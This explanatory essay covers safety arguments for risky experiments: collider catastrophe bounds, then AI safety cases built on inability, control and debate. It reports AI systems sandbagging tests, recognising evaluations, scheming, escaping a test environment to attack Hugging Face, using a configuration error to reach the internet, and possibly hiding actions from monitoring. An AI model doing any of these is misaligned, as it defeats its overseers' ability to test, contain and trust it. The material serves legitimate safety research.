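Cosmic rays are protons and heavier nuclei that travel through space, some of them with far more energy than any collider can supply. The argument from cosmic rays goes as follows:

1. Suppose that the collider's collisions could cause the catastrophe.
2. Cosmic rays cause the same kind of collision, so they could cause it too.
3. They have caused vastly more of these collisions than the collider will, so the catastrophe would almost certainly have happened already.
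4. It would have destroyed things that still exist.

Jaffe and colleagues don't use the term "proof by contradiction" either, but step 4 contradicts the supposition in step 1. The argument also puts an upper bound on the risk, because it is failure-free testing in which natural collisions are the tests. If *N* natural collisions have caused no catastrophe, the chance that a collider producing *n* collisions will cause one is at most about *n*/*N*.

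For the vacuum, Jaffe and colleagues updated Piet Hut and Martin Rees's 1983 calculation, which counts collisions in our past light cone, the region of space and time from which light could have reached us by now. About 10^47 collisions between iron nuclei have occurred there at or above RHIC's energy. RHIC was to produce about 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years, so the chance of a disaster is at most about 2 × 10^−36. If only nuclei as heavy as gold count, the limit rises to 2 × 10^−26, because such nuclei are rare in cosmic rays. Ord and colleagues would point out that both limits are so small that the chance of a mistake in the argument matters far more.

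The question arose again with the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) compared its planned proton collisions with cosmic rays of at least 10^17 electronvolts, which release as much energy when they hit a stationary proton. More than 3 × 10^22 such rays have struck the Earth since it formed. Each of the LHC's two largest detectors was to record about 10^17 collisions, so the Earth has already undergone the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes. The figure is about a billion for the Sun and about 10^31 for all the stars in the visible universe.

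### Which collisions count as the same

Step 2 is the weakest part of the argument, as the case of strange matter shows. Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark, up and down. Strange matter would also contain many strange quarks. Physicists call a small lump of it a strangelet, and nobody has found one. A strangelet with a negative charge would attract a nearby nucleus, absorb it, and capture electrons until its charge was negative again. It might repeat this process until it had converted the whole Earth into strange matter.

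Jaffe and colleagues identified four necessary conditions for this disaster. Strange matter must be stable in bulk, small lumps of it, called strangelets, must last long enough to do damage, a collision must be able to produce them, and their stable form must have a negative charge. They gave theoretical reasons to doubt all four. Collisions at RHIC are extremely hot and a strangelet is comparatively cold, so making one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. They estimated from measurements at lower energies that a typical dangerous strangelet would appear once in 10^46 collisions.

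They also used the Moon as evidence that depended less on theory. The Earth's surface is a poor comparison because cosmic rays mostly hit light nuclei in the atmosphere. The Moon has no atmosphere, and its soil contains iron. A dangerous strangelet that came to rest there would have converted the Moon to strange matter.

But a cosmic ray hits a nucleus that is standing still, much as a moving car hits a parked one, and the wreckage keeps moving. At RHIC two beams meet head-on, so the products can be almost at rest. A strangelet made on the Moon would have to slow down in the lunar soil, and collisions with other nuclei might break it up first. To allow for this, Jaffe and colleagues counted only one lunar collision in a million. The resulting limits depend heavily on which collisions count as similar to RHIC's:

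| Collisions counted | Number on the Moon in 5 billion years | Number after the allowance | Limit on the chance of disaster at RHIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron with iron, at an older accelerator's energy | 10^28 | 10^22 | 2 × 10^−11 |
| Gold with iron, at an older accelerator's energy | 10^23 | 10^17 | 2 × 10^−6 |
| Iron with iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10^22 | 2 × 10^16 | 10^−5 |
| Gold with iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10^17 | 2 × 10^11 | 1 (no limit) |

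"Gold" here includes all nuclei of about that weight or more. Jaffe and colleagues took the first row very seriously because theory suggests that strangelets form more easily at lower energies and that iron is heavy enough. A reader who insists on a close match to RHIC has to use the last row, where the Moon provides no reassurance. The choice between the rows depends on theory, so the limits are less purely empirical than they look.

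Three other physicists, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, made the worst-case assumption that strangelets form only at rest relative to the centre of the collision. Every strangelet made on the Moon would then move fast and break up, so they turned to cosmic rays that collide with each other in space, where some of the products are slow. Gas clouds would eventually carry such strangelets into new stars, and a strangelet would then destroy its star in a supernova-like explosion. Only a few supernovae occur per thousand years in each galaxy, which gave a limit of 2 × 10^−8 on the risk from RHIC's ten years.

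This limit also has a gap. A strangelet that lasted longer than a ten-millionth of a second could come to rest in matter near the collider and start to grow, but if it decayed within a few million years, it would not survive in space long enough to enter a star. To escape both limits, strangelets would have to form only at rest and have a lifetime within this range. Jaffe and colleagues called the first assumption "bizarre" and the second "highly contrived", but they conceded that observation alone could not provide a fully satisfactory limit, and in the end they relied on theory. They also pointed out, correctly, that an assumption that defeats a limit does not make the disaster more likely.

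### Black holes and dense stars

For black holes, Jaffe and colleagues relied on theory from the start. They calculated that gravity in a RHIC collision reaches at most 10^−22 on a scale where a black hole forms at 1, and saw no point in refining the estimate. Their co-author Frank Wilczek had already dismissed the idea in public. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) says that advances in string theory later undermined his theoretical reasons for thinking that present-day accelerators could not make black holes. In some theories, space has extra dimensions that are too small to notice, and gravity becomes much stronger at very short distances. Ellis and colleagues accepted in 2008 that the LHC might produce microscopic black holes if one of these theories was true.

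The safety argument then needed the further premise that such small black holes evaporate almost at once, as Stephen Hawking's theory implies. Physicists broadly agree that they do, but no experiment has directly detected the radiation they would emit. Eric Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the dispute, describes how the case for the LHC's safety shifted from relying on evaporation to relying on cosmic rays.

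The objection about speed applies here too. A stable black hole made by a cosmic ray would move at nearly the speed of light, and if it had no electric charge it could pass straight through the Earth. One made by the LHC could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it.

Ellis and colleagues answered first that most of these black holes would be charged, because they would form from charged quarks. Electrical forces would stop a charged black hole inside the Earth or the Sun, whatever its initial speed. If the LHC could make stable charged black holes, cosmic rays would already have left billions of them in both bodies, with no visible effect. A black hole could lose its charge, but this process is so similar to Hawking radiation that if one did not occur, the other probably would not either. A black hole that is both stable and neutral would therefore require a further departure from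 known physics.

In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano assumed for the sake of argument that the LHC could create stable black holes. They looked for objects dense enough to stop a fast, neutral black hole. A white dwarf, the remnant of a star like the Sun, packs about the Sun's mass into a body the size of the Earth, and a neutron star is far denser. Their argument depends on how many spacetime dimensions matter at the LHC's energies. With seven or more, a black hole inside the Earth would grow so slowly that the planet would survive for billions of years. With five or six, it could grow faster, but cosmic rays would then have created black holes that destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars long before those stars reached their observed ages.

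The second half of the argument needs several premises about the stars:

- Cosmic rays must reach the star with enough energy. A strong magnetic field would drain their energy on the way in, so the white dwarfs must have weak fields. Neutron stars usually have much stronger ones.
- Enough of the rays must be protons or other light nuclei. An iron nucleus shares its energy among 56 protons and neutrons, so each of its collisions is weaker.
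- The star must be massive enough to stop the black hole, and astronomers must have estimated its age correctly.
- The black hole must grow inside the star about as fast as the calculation predicts. An error here is less worrying than it sounds, because a black hole that grew more slowly than expected everywhere would also grow more slowly inside the Earth.

According to *The Black Hole Case*, the argument depended on eight white dwarfs. It does not need a large sample, because if black holes should have destroyed every star of a certain type within a few million years, a single older star of that type is a counterexample. A critic would have to show that astronomers had misjudged the mass, age or magnetic field of all eight, or that all eight shared some unknown protection.

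### The evidence of our own survival

Suppose that 1,000 planets develop life and a natural catastrophe destroys 999 of them. Historians on the remaining planet find an unbroken record of survival and may conclude that catastrophes are rare. They would find the same record if catastrophes really were rare, so it does not help them decide. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argue that many earlier limits on the frequency of such disasters give a false sense of security because observers exist only in places that have escaped destruction. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) similarly argues that such selection effects erase or heavily distort the Earth's geological record.

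Observer selection weakens some of the collider evidence more than the rest, and its effect is strongest for vacuum decay. A bubble of new vacuum expands at the speed of light, so nobody could see one coming or survive its arrival, and any observer will find that none has arrived yet. The 10^47 past collisions are therefore much weaker evidence of safety than they seem. The Earth's survival has the same weakness. The survival of white dwarfs does not, because people could watch a distant star explode and live to record it. The Moon's survival is an intermediate case, since its conversion to strange matter might or might not have prevented human life.

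Tegmark and Bostrom proposed a way to account for this selection when estimating the danger. If catastrophes were frequent, habitable places would disappear quickly, and most observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history. The Earth formed relatively late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. From this and the estimated ages of other planets, they calculated with 99.9% confidence that natural catastrophes of this kind strike a given place less than once in a billion years.

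For the vacuum, a limit of once in a billion years is still very strict when converted into a risk from a collider, though it sounds frequent beside a figure like 10^−36. Ellis and colleagues estimate that natural collisions across the universe are equivalent to about 3 × 10^13 LHC programmes every second, or about 10^21 a year. If all of these together destroy our surroundings less than once in a billion years, the chance for one programme is roughly 10^−30 or less. The selection effect weakens the original argument, but the argument remains strong because there have been so many natural collisions.

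The reasoning is less secure for disasters that destroy only a planet. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* claims to find a fundamental error in it. If catastrophes strike existing planets at a constant rate, planets that formed early and late have the same chance of surviving their first 4.5 billion years, so the date of the Earth's formation provides no information about the rate. The inference works only if the catastrophe would also have prevented planets from forming, at every time since the Big Bang. A change in the vacuum meets that condition, but a strangelet that consumes one planet does not. For strangelets and black holes, evidence from other bodies is therefore more useful than evidence of our own survival.

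### Independent support for the premises

The number of cosmic rays is the best-supported premise. Several experiments had measured it for reasons unrelated to collider safety, and *Comparison of cosmic ray flux at sqrt(s) > 14 TeV with LHC luminosity* (2008) gives a separate count of 6.0 × 10^22 collisions with the Earth and 7.1 × 10^26 with the Sun. These are about twice the figures of Ellis and colleagues, but the difference hardly matters when the safety margin is a factor of 100,000 or more. The premise that a collision has the same effect whichever particle is moving is also well supported, because it follows from relativity, which physicists have tested in many other ways. This premise covers only the collision itself, so what happens to the products afterwards needs a separate argument.

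Astronomers had worked out the masses, ages and magnetic fields in the white dwarf catalogues for other purposes. The calculation that combined these data was less independent of the safety review. Mangano wrote it with Giddings, and he was also one of the five members of the LHC group that relied on it. Four of the five, including Mangano, worked in the theory division of CERN, which was building the LHC.

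The theoretical premises about strangelets gained support after 2000. Ellis and colleagues report that the mix of particles produced at RHIC agreed well with a simple thermodynamic model. According to that model, the LHC would produce even fewer strangelets than RHIC, if they exist at all. This was good evidence for the LHC, but it couldn't have informed the decision to switch on RHIC because it came from running RHIC. Black hole evaporation still had no direct experimental support in 2008, which is one reason the argument from dense stars mattered.

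### How small a risk is small enough

Showing that a risk is below a limit such as 2 × 10^−8 does not establish whether it is acceptable. Kent (2003) objected in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the physicists had decided this themselves, without comparing their figures with any standard used for other dangers.

The atmospheric case had left the same gap, because LA-602 contains no probability. In a magazine interview published in 1959, Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project, reportedly said that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent could find no basis for this figure in LA-602. Bethe told Kent through a colleague that Compton had probably made the figure up and that it was "far, far too large".

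For RHIC, Kent multiplied the limits on the risk by the world's population, then about 6 billion. The limit of 2 × 10^−8 from supernovae allows for up to 120 expected deaths, and a limit of 10^−5 from the Moon allows for 60,000. He thought no government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. British rules for nuclear waste aimed to keep the risk of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million per year. By the same standard, the risk of killing everyone should be far below 10^−15 per year, or far below 10^−22 if future generations count. The limits from the Moon and supernovae are all much higher than these targets.

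Some of the physicists' claims were mistaken. Dar and colleagues wrote that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years, but their upper limit on the risk of destroying the Earth was 2 × 10^−8 for the planned ten years. Over a period 50 million times as long, that limit rises to 1, so it does not exclude the almost certain destruction of the Earth. In the first version of their review, Jaffe and colleagues wrote that limits as weak as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error".

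Kent later suggested how the physicists might have gone wrong. If a disaster at RHIC were almost certain, cosmic rays should have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its chance of surviving would be about e^(−10,000), which is practically zero. The Moon's survival therefore refutes the claim that a disaster is almost certain. But a safety case must also refute the claim that a disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance. In that case, cosmic rays should have made about one dangerous strangelet on the Moon, and its chance of surviving would be e^(−1), or 37%, so its survival does not contradict the claim. On this account, the physicists assumed too strong a version of the harm, and refuting it did not rule out a smaller risk that still mattered.

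After Kent's criticism, Jaffe and colleagues removed the reassuring phrases and said they did not try to decide what limit would be acceptable. As Kent understood it, the US government had by then approved the experiments based partly on the first version, and he knew of no effort to seek approval again.

Kent's standard has critics. De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. Others argued that a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, which Kent put at roughly one in a billion per year. Kent replied that a company that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that many more die of natural causes. He accepted that an experiment's benefits may justify some risk, but the public had been told that the risk was negligible, which is a different claim. He stressed that the figures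 were limits, not estimates. If current theory is right, the true risk is zero, and Kent did not dispute that the theoretical arguments might be convincing enough on their own.

His main proposal was to agree on an acceptable limit before anyone plans a particular experiment, and to involve experts who have no stake in it. An earlier paper of his, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, also recommended appointing one team to argue that an experiment is safe and another to look for flaws. Physicists normally ignore hypotheses with a 1% chance of being true, because pursuing them all would slow science down. But when the hypothesis is that an experiment will destroy the Earth, even a one in a million chance of error is alarmingly high, so someone needs to be assigned to take the hypothesis seriously.

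## Arguing that an AI system is not capable of the harm

Testers can check whether an AI system is capable of a harm by giving it safer tasks that it would have to manage before it could cause the harm. If the system fails these tasks, the testers can argue that it is not capable of the harm. Safety researchers call this an inability argument. Testers use safer tasks because they can't ask the system to help a terrorist group build a biological weapon and wait to see whether an epidemic follows. They also have no record like the one physicists used to put a limit on the danger from a collider. The physicists could count collisions that had already happened in nature, but a new AI system did not exist before its developer trained it.

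*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) compares the AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is in jail, which corresponds to an argument that the developer's restrictions control the system. It is also safe if the robber never steals, which corresponds to an argument that the system is trustworthy. In an inability argument, the robber is a baby who cannot walk, so the diamond is safe even in an unlocked room. Such an argument has to hold even if the developer removes every restriction and publishes the system for anyone to copy.

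### The chain of conditions

A proxy task is a test task chosen so that a system that fails it could not carry out the harmful activity. Elicitation is the effort to bring out the best performance a system is capable of in a test. With these two terms, the argument has four steps:

1. If the system is capable of the harm, it can carry out at least one of the harmful strategies on the testers' list.
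2. If it can carry out one of those strategies, it can do the proxy tasks.
3. If it can do the proxy tasks, it does them in a test with strong elicitation.
4. It does not do them in such a test.

By contraposition, since the system cannot do the proxy tasks, it cannot carry out any listed strategy, and so it is not capable of the harm. This can be written as a proof by contradiction, like the pressure vessel argument, though Clymer and colleagues do not call it one. If the system were capable of the harm, it would have succeeded in the test, which contradicts its recorded failure.

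Clymer and colleagues list six premises. Two of them support step 1. The first is that a red team, a group that plays the part of the attackers, has identified harmful strategies, and the second is that the team is about as good at finding them as real attackers and the AI system itself. Step 2 depends on the proxy tasks being adequate. Step 3 depends on fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a task, reliably bringing out the system's ability to do that task. The fifth premise is the test result, which is step 4. The last is that the system stays incapable for as long as it is in service. Without it, the conclusion applies only to the system on the day of the test.

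If a dangerous system would probably, but not certainly, succeed at the proxy tasks, we can't use contraposition to conclude that a system that fails them is not dangerous. How likely it is to be dangerous after failing depends on how likely it was to be dangerous beforehand.

### Whether a proxy task is necessary for the harm

Clymer and colleagues give three illustrations of how a harm leads to a proxy task:

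| Harm | Strategy | Proxy task |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists develop a biological weapon | They ask a chatbot for detailed instructions | Answer more than half of a set of questions about developing such weapons |
| An AI system gains destructive power on its own | It earns money and copies itself across the internet | Open an account on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs |
| An AI system steals a more powerful, dangerous model | It breaks into a laboratory's servers through the network | Find weaknesses in a login system, given the relevant information |

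The questions about weapons come closest to a necessary condition, since a chatbot that can write working instructions presumably knows the basic facts. The other two are weaker. A system could earn money by writing software or committing fraud without using Mechanical Turk, and it could fail to open an account only because the site blocks automated visitors. Likewise, a thief who already has an employee's password does not need to find a weakness in the login system.

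*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) requires an adequate proxy task to be one where failure implies that the danger in question is of no concern. It also describes proxy tasks as tasks on which performance correlates with the dangerous capability, but correlation is not enough for this argument. Skill at chess may correlate with skill at mathematics, but some excellent mathematicians cannot play chess, so failure at chess does not rule out skill at mathematics.

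The easier a proxy task is, the clearer it is that a dangerous system would have to be able to do it. A system that cannot answer basic questions about viruses can hardly guide someone through making one. But harmless systems soon learn to answer basic questions too, and the test then no longer separates them from dangerous ones. A harder task stays useful for longer, but it is less clear that a dangerous system would need to be able to do it.

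### One branch of a safety case about cyberattacks

Goemans and colleagues turned the inability argument into an argument pattern, which is a reusable structure with slots for a particular system and its evidence. They drew it in the CAE notation and chose cyberattacks because experts understand these dangers comparatively well. One branch goes from the main claim down to a test result:

| Claim | Defeaters for this claim or the step below it |
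|---|---|
| The system poses no unacceptable cyber risk | New kinds of attack may do harm before anyone notices them |
| It poses no unacceptable risk through conventional attacks | Some methods of attack are secret for reasons of national security |
| It cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" in finding or exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure | Evaluators may pick tasks that the system does badly, and separate scores may miss how skills combine |
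| It scores below the apprentice's level on two sets of hacking exercises | The evaluators may not have brought out its full ability |
| In an automated test with human oversight, its score was below that level | Attackers may have better tools or data, or the system may have failed on purpose |

The exercises are "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. A program can mark them because the player either finds the text or does not. One set tests whether the AI system can find flaws in software, and the other tests whether it can exploit them. Failing the first set would not be enough to show that the AI system is incapable of the harm, because an attacker can exploit flaws that somebody else has found and published.

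The scores mean little until the evaluators know how people perform on the same exercises. Suppose that, out of 40 exercises, a non-expert with a search engine solves 6, an apprentice solves 18, and the AI system on its own solves 10. The system is below the apprentice's level, but a non-expert working with it might solve 20, because a person can notice when it is stuck and suggest another approach. Goemans and colleagues therefore describe both automated tests and human uplift experiments, in which people attempt the tasks with the system's help. These experiments are expensive, and volunteers may not try as hard as real criminals.

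The top of the branch divides all cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones, a division that is complete by definition. But nobody can test a system's ability to carry out attacks that nobody has thought of. For novel attacks, the template relies on monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the system offline. The developer has a financial reason not to use that plan, and the plan cannot work once other people have copied the system. The template is therefore an inability argument only for attacks that experts already know about.

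Goemans and colleagues assume some side claims without support, including that a test can understate a system's ability only if elicitation is poor or the system fails deliberately. They also do not give the main claim a probability, because a number would make the argument look more rigorous than current methods allow.

### Routes to the harm that the testers omit

To limit the work, Goemans and colleagues suggest testing at least the easiest ways of causing harm. If a system cannot manage those, they argue, it is unlikely to be dangerous in harder ways. This is another use of contraposition, and it assumes that whatever is hard for people is also hard for AI systems. A system might spot a subtle error in a million lines of code but be unable to navigate a website's menus. Choosing tests by human difficulty could therefore miss the harm that the system is best equipped to cause.

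The template also measures danger by how much a system improves an attacker's skill. An already skilled criminal might use the system to attack a thousand companies instead of ten without becoming more skilled. Goemans and colleagues recognise this gap and leave larger or more frequent attacks, and attacks by AI systems acting on their own, to further research.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a related omission at OpenAI. In 2026, OpenAI let some staff use a model that could work on a problem for a long time, and the model failed in ways that the tests before deployment had not captured. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the incidents, and concluded that tests are most useful when their tasks resemble those in real use and last as long. The failures were unwanted actions and do not show that the model was capable of a catastrophe, but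 an inability argument based on short tasks would have the same weakness as the original tests. Tests built from past incidents are also limited, because they cover only the routes to harm that someone has already seen.

### How hard the testers tried

A developer can show that a system has a dangerous capability by getting it to do the task once. Showing that it lacks the capability is harder, because a failure may only mean that the testers prompted the system badly. According to Clymer and colleagues, careful prompting alone can greatly improve a language model's results.

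In 2024 they regarded supervised fine-tuning as the best method of elicitation for this purpose. The red team carries out the proxy task itself, records each step and trains the system on the records. If the system still fails, that is strong evidence that it cannot do the task, at least by the recorded method. Failure after reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, is weaker evidence. A system that never happens to succeed earns no reward, so there is nothing to strengthen, even if it could have learned the task from an example.

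Supervised fine-tuning can also fail to bring out an ability. The testers may demonstrate a method that doesn't suit the system, the examples may be too few or too similar, or the training process may go wrong. A sufficiently advanced system might resist the training. Step 3 of the argument depends on fine-tuning, but Clymer and colleagues say that researchers do not understand well when it is reliable.

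How hard the testers should try depends on the attacker they have in mind. Goemans and colleagues think limited effort may be enough when the attackers are amateurs. For sophisticated attackers, they recommend adding tools such as a web browser, improving the prompts and the surrounding software, and repeating this until the gains are small. Even then, a government might have a private collection of software flaws that would make better training material than anything the testers have.

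The number of attempts also matters. A system that succeeds at a proxy task in 5% of attempts has about a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row, but an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 99.4% chance of at least one success. By the earlier rule for failure-free testing, with success and failure reversed, testers need about 3,000 attempts without a success to claim with 95% confidence that the system succeeds less than once in 1,000. A claim that a system cannot do something therefore means that its success rate is below some limit, and the safety case should state that limit and how many attempts an attacker could make.

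### Improvements after the test

The premise that the system stays incapable can become false even if nobody changes the system itself. Developers often put a language model inside other software, called scaffolding, that gives it tools, keeps notes for it or divides a task into steps. Better scaffolding can make the same model much more capable. A red team is unlikely to find the best scaffolding for every task, and someone may invent better scaffolding after the test. A system that continues to learn while in use may also gain the capability after the test. Clymer and colleagues imagine one that could not help to develop a biological weapon when it was tested, but works out the missing steps after hundreds of conversations with biology professors.

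A developer can repeat the tests after release and withdraw the system if the results change. This works only if nobody else has a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. If the weights are public, the inability argument has to cover every future improvement that users might make.

Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend a margin of safety, which testers can measure with easier versions of a task or with its component parts. In the example with 40 exercises, the system solved 10 and the limit was 18. Scaffolding that raised its score by half would take it to 15, which is below the limit, but doubling its score would take it to 20, which is above the limit.

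Margins on long tasks can be deceptive. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, uses a simulated attack on a computer network with 32 steps. As a simplified model of such a test, suppose that a system has the same chance of completing each step and that one failed step ends the attack:

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
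| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

A system that succeeds at each step 90% of the time would probably not complete the attack in ten attempts, and its testers might report that it was incapable. A modest improvement, to 98% per step, would let it complete the attack half the time. Testers who record how many steps the system completes get much earlier warning than those who record only whether it finishes.

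### Models that recognise tests

Step 3 assumes that a system performs as well as it can and does not deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, but OpenAI listed it as a research category in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks.

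To fail a test on purpose, a model usually has to recognise that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, reported a rise in this evaluation awareness among models in training. A model that recognises a test may still do its best. But the more often models recognise tests, the harder it is to assume that they behave the same way in tests as in use. By September 2026, OpenAI was recommending that developers track this awareness and set "blocking thresholds" for it, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026).

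Fine-tuning a model on successful examples offers some protection, because it should bring out a skill that the model is hiding. Goemans and colleagues argue that a model could resist this only after a sudden, large jump in capability. A developer can look for such a jump by comparing the model with earlier and smaller models in the same family. This evidence is also limited, because fine-tuning can fail for the ordinary reasons described above.

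*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) is about scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In one of the paper's arguments, called scheming inability, the harm to rule out is scheming itself. A system would need certain abilities to scheme, such as reasoning about its own situation and about who is watching it, so a system that lacks them cannot scheme.

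Testing for these abilities risks circularity, because a system that could scheme might hide its ability to do so. The tests are more convincing for weaker models, which fail at tasks far easier than successful deception. They become less convincing as evaluation awareness rises, since recognising a test is one of the abilities a schemer would use.

In a sketch of possible safety cases for more dangerous systems, Anthropic imagined a developer who could not rule out that its model was able to cause a catastrophe, or that it was able to sandbag tests. Seeing the model fail more proxy tasks would do little to help this developer, because the model might be failing all of them on purpose.

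### When the system can do the proxy task

If a system does the proxy task, step 4 is false, and the inability argument no longer gives any reason to think the system is safe. The system is not necessarily dangerous, just as someone who can pick a lock in a classroom may still be unable to rob a bank. But the developer has the burden of proof, so they need either a harder proxy task that the system still fails or a different argument.

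In the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 results, a model completed all 32 steps of the institute's attack. A safety case for such a model can no longer cite the attack as something the model cannot do. The developer could still argue that real networks are harder to attack because people defend them, but would then need to test the model against an active defence.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework shows how a company can build this change of argument into its rules. It defines two levels of dangerous capability: High, where a system could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical, where it could introduce unprecedented new ways. OpenAI must have safeguards before it deploys a High system, and for a Critical system it also needs them during development. An argument that a model lacks Critical capability therefore supports training it without the safeguards required during development.

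The argument that a system is not capable of the harm failed for GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI determined that the model might have Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI then required its strictest security for all work involving Astra and kept a significant number of training and testing jobs on hold until their environments met the new standard. It took these steps without waiting for proof that the model could cause the harm. In September it designated Astra as a Critical system for cybersecurity.

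A developer that can no longer argue that a system is incapable of one harm may still be able to argue that it is incapable of a worse one. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report published with the model in September 2026, treats one threshold for chemical and biological weapons as reached and a higher one as not reached. The company needs safeguards for the lower threshold but can still rely on the model's inability for the higher one, provided the premises of that argument hold.

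Clymer and colleagues express one such change of argument as a rule with two alternative conditions. A system is likely to be safe if it cannot copy itself and survive on the internet, or if its weights are secure and the developer monitors what it does well enough. When the first condition fails, the developer must meet both parts of the second. The developer then has a control argument with the same structure as before. If the system could cause the harm, it could evade the restrictions, but it fails to evade them when testers try to make it do so.

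A control argument has extra premises about the restrictions, and these can fail too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the incident showed why it should not rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models.

Clymer and colleagues had expected developers to turn to other arguments as systems improved. They rated tests of dangerous capabilities as practical and potentially strong, but gave these tests the lowest rating for how well they would apply to more powerful systems. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work, measured by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities in their examples, such as earning enough to keep copies of itself running on the internet. As a general-purpose system becomes more useful,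 an inability argument can exclude fewer harms.

### How OpenAI used safety cases in late 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document a system's safety before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepted that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability. The guidelines do not cover how a model is used after training, inside or outside the company.

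The guidelines concentrate on training a model to behave as intended, containing it and monitoring it. These measures correspond to arguments from trustworthiness and control, and would matter little if the company could show that its models were incapable of serious harm. A Chinese news report, Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), describes the procedure for reviewing each safety case. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk, which the training team must answer. The approvers include a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can veto the run. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must start its plan for pausing the affected runs.

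In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worried about the reliance on listing risks one by one, which raises the same problem of omitted routes.

OpenAI was already pausing the training of its most capable models when it published the guidelines, because one had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, OpenAI fixed them, and training resumed on 1 October. This test applied elicitation to a control argument, and it is better evidence than a log that shows no incidents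 because the agents were trying to escape. It still supports only the claim that these agents found no further way out in the time they had.

Outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, found other weaknesses. They reported in October that agents could have used one flaw to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards on its production systems, but they had not verified this. A safety case that cited the monitoring would therefore have depended on OpenAI's claim that it had fixed these flaws.

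By November, OpenAI said it had introduced a safety case process, with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. The company said it used several layers of protection to depend less on any one of them, but the layers may still fail together. For example, OpenAI's monitoring works better when a model writes down its intentions, so a model that did not write down its reasoning could weaken every safeguard that depends on reading it.

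InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (1 December 2026), a Greek news report, described a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass an agreed limit on capability. OpenAI favoured setting the limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, along with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous through better scaffolding while its perplexity stayed the same. A limit based on perplexity alone would not then require its developer to demonstrate anything new.

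## Arguing from the outcome of an AI system's training

If a system is capable of the harm, its developer can no longer use an inability argument, but may still be able to argue that training has made the system behave well. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines such an argument for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The unacceptable impact is sabotage. The agent could fake data or hide bugs in its code, leading the company to rely on false results.

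The agent's research may be too difficult for people to check directly for sabotage, so the argument starts from how the developer trains the agent. Some of the evidence the argument needs does not exist yet, and the sketch is partly meant to identify what researchers still have to discover.

### Training by debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot easily answer. One system answers a question, another argues against the answer, and a judge rewards the winner. Both systems learn from these rewards through reinforcement learning.

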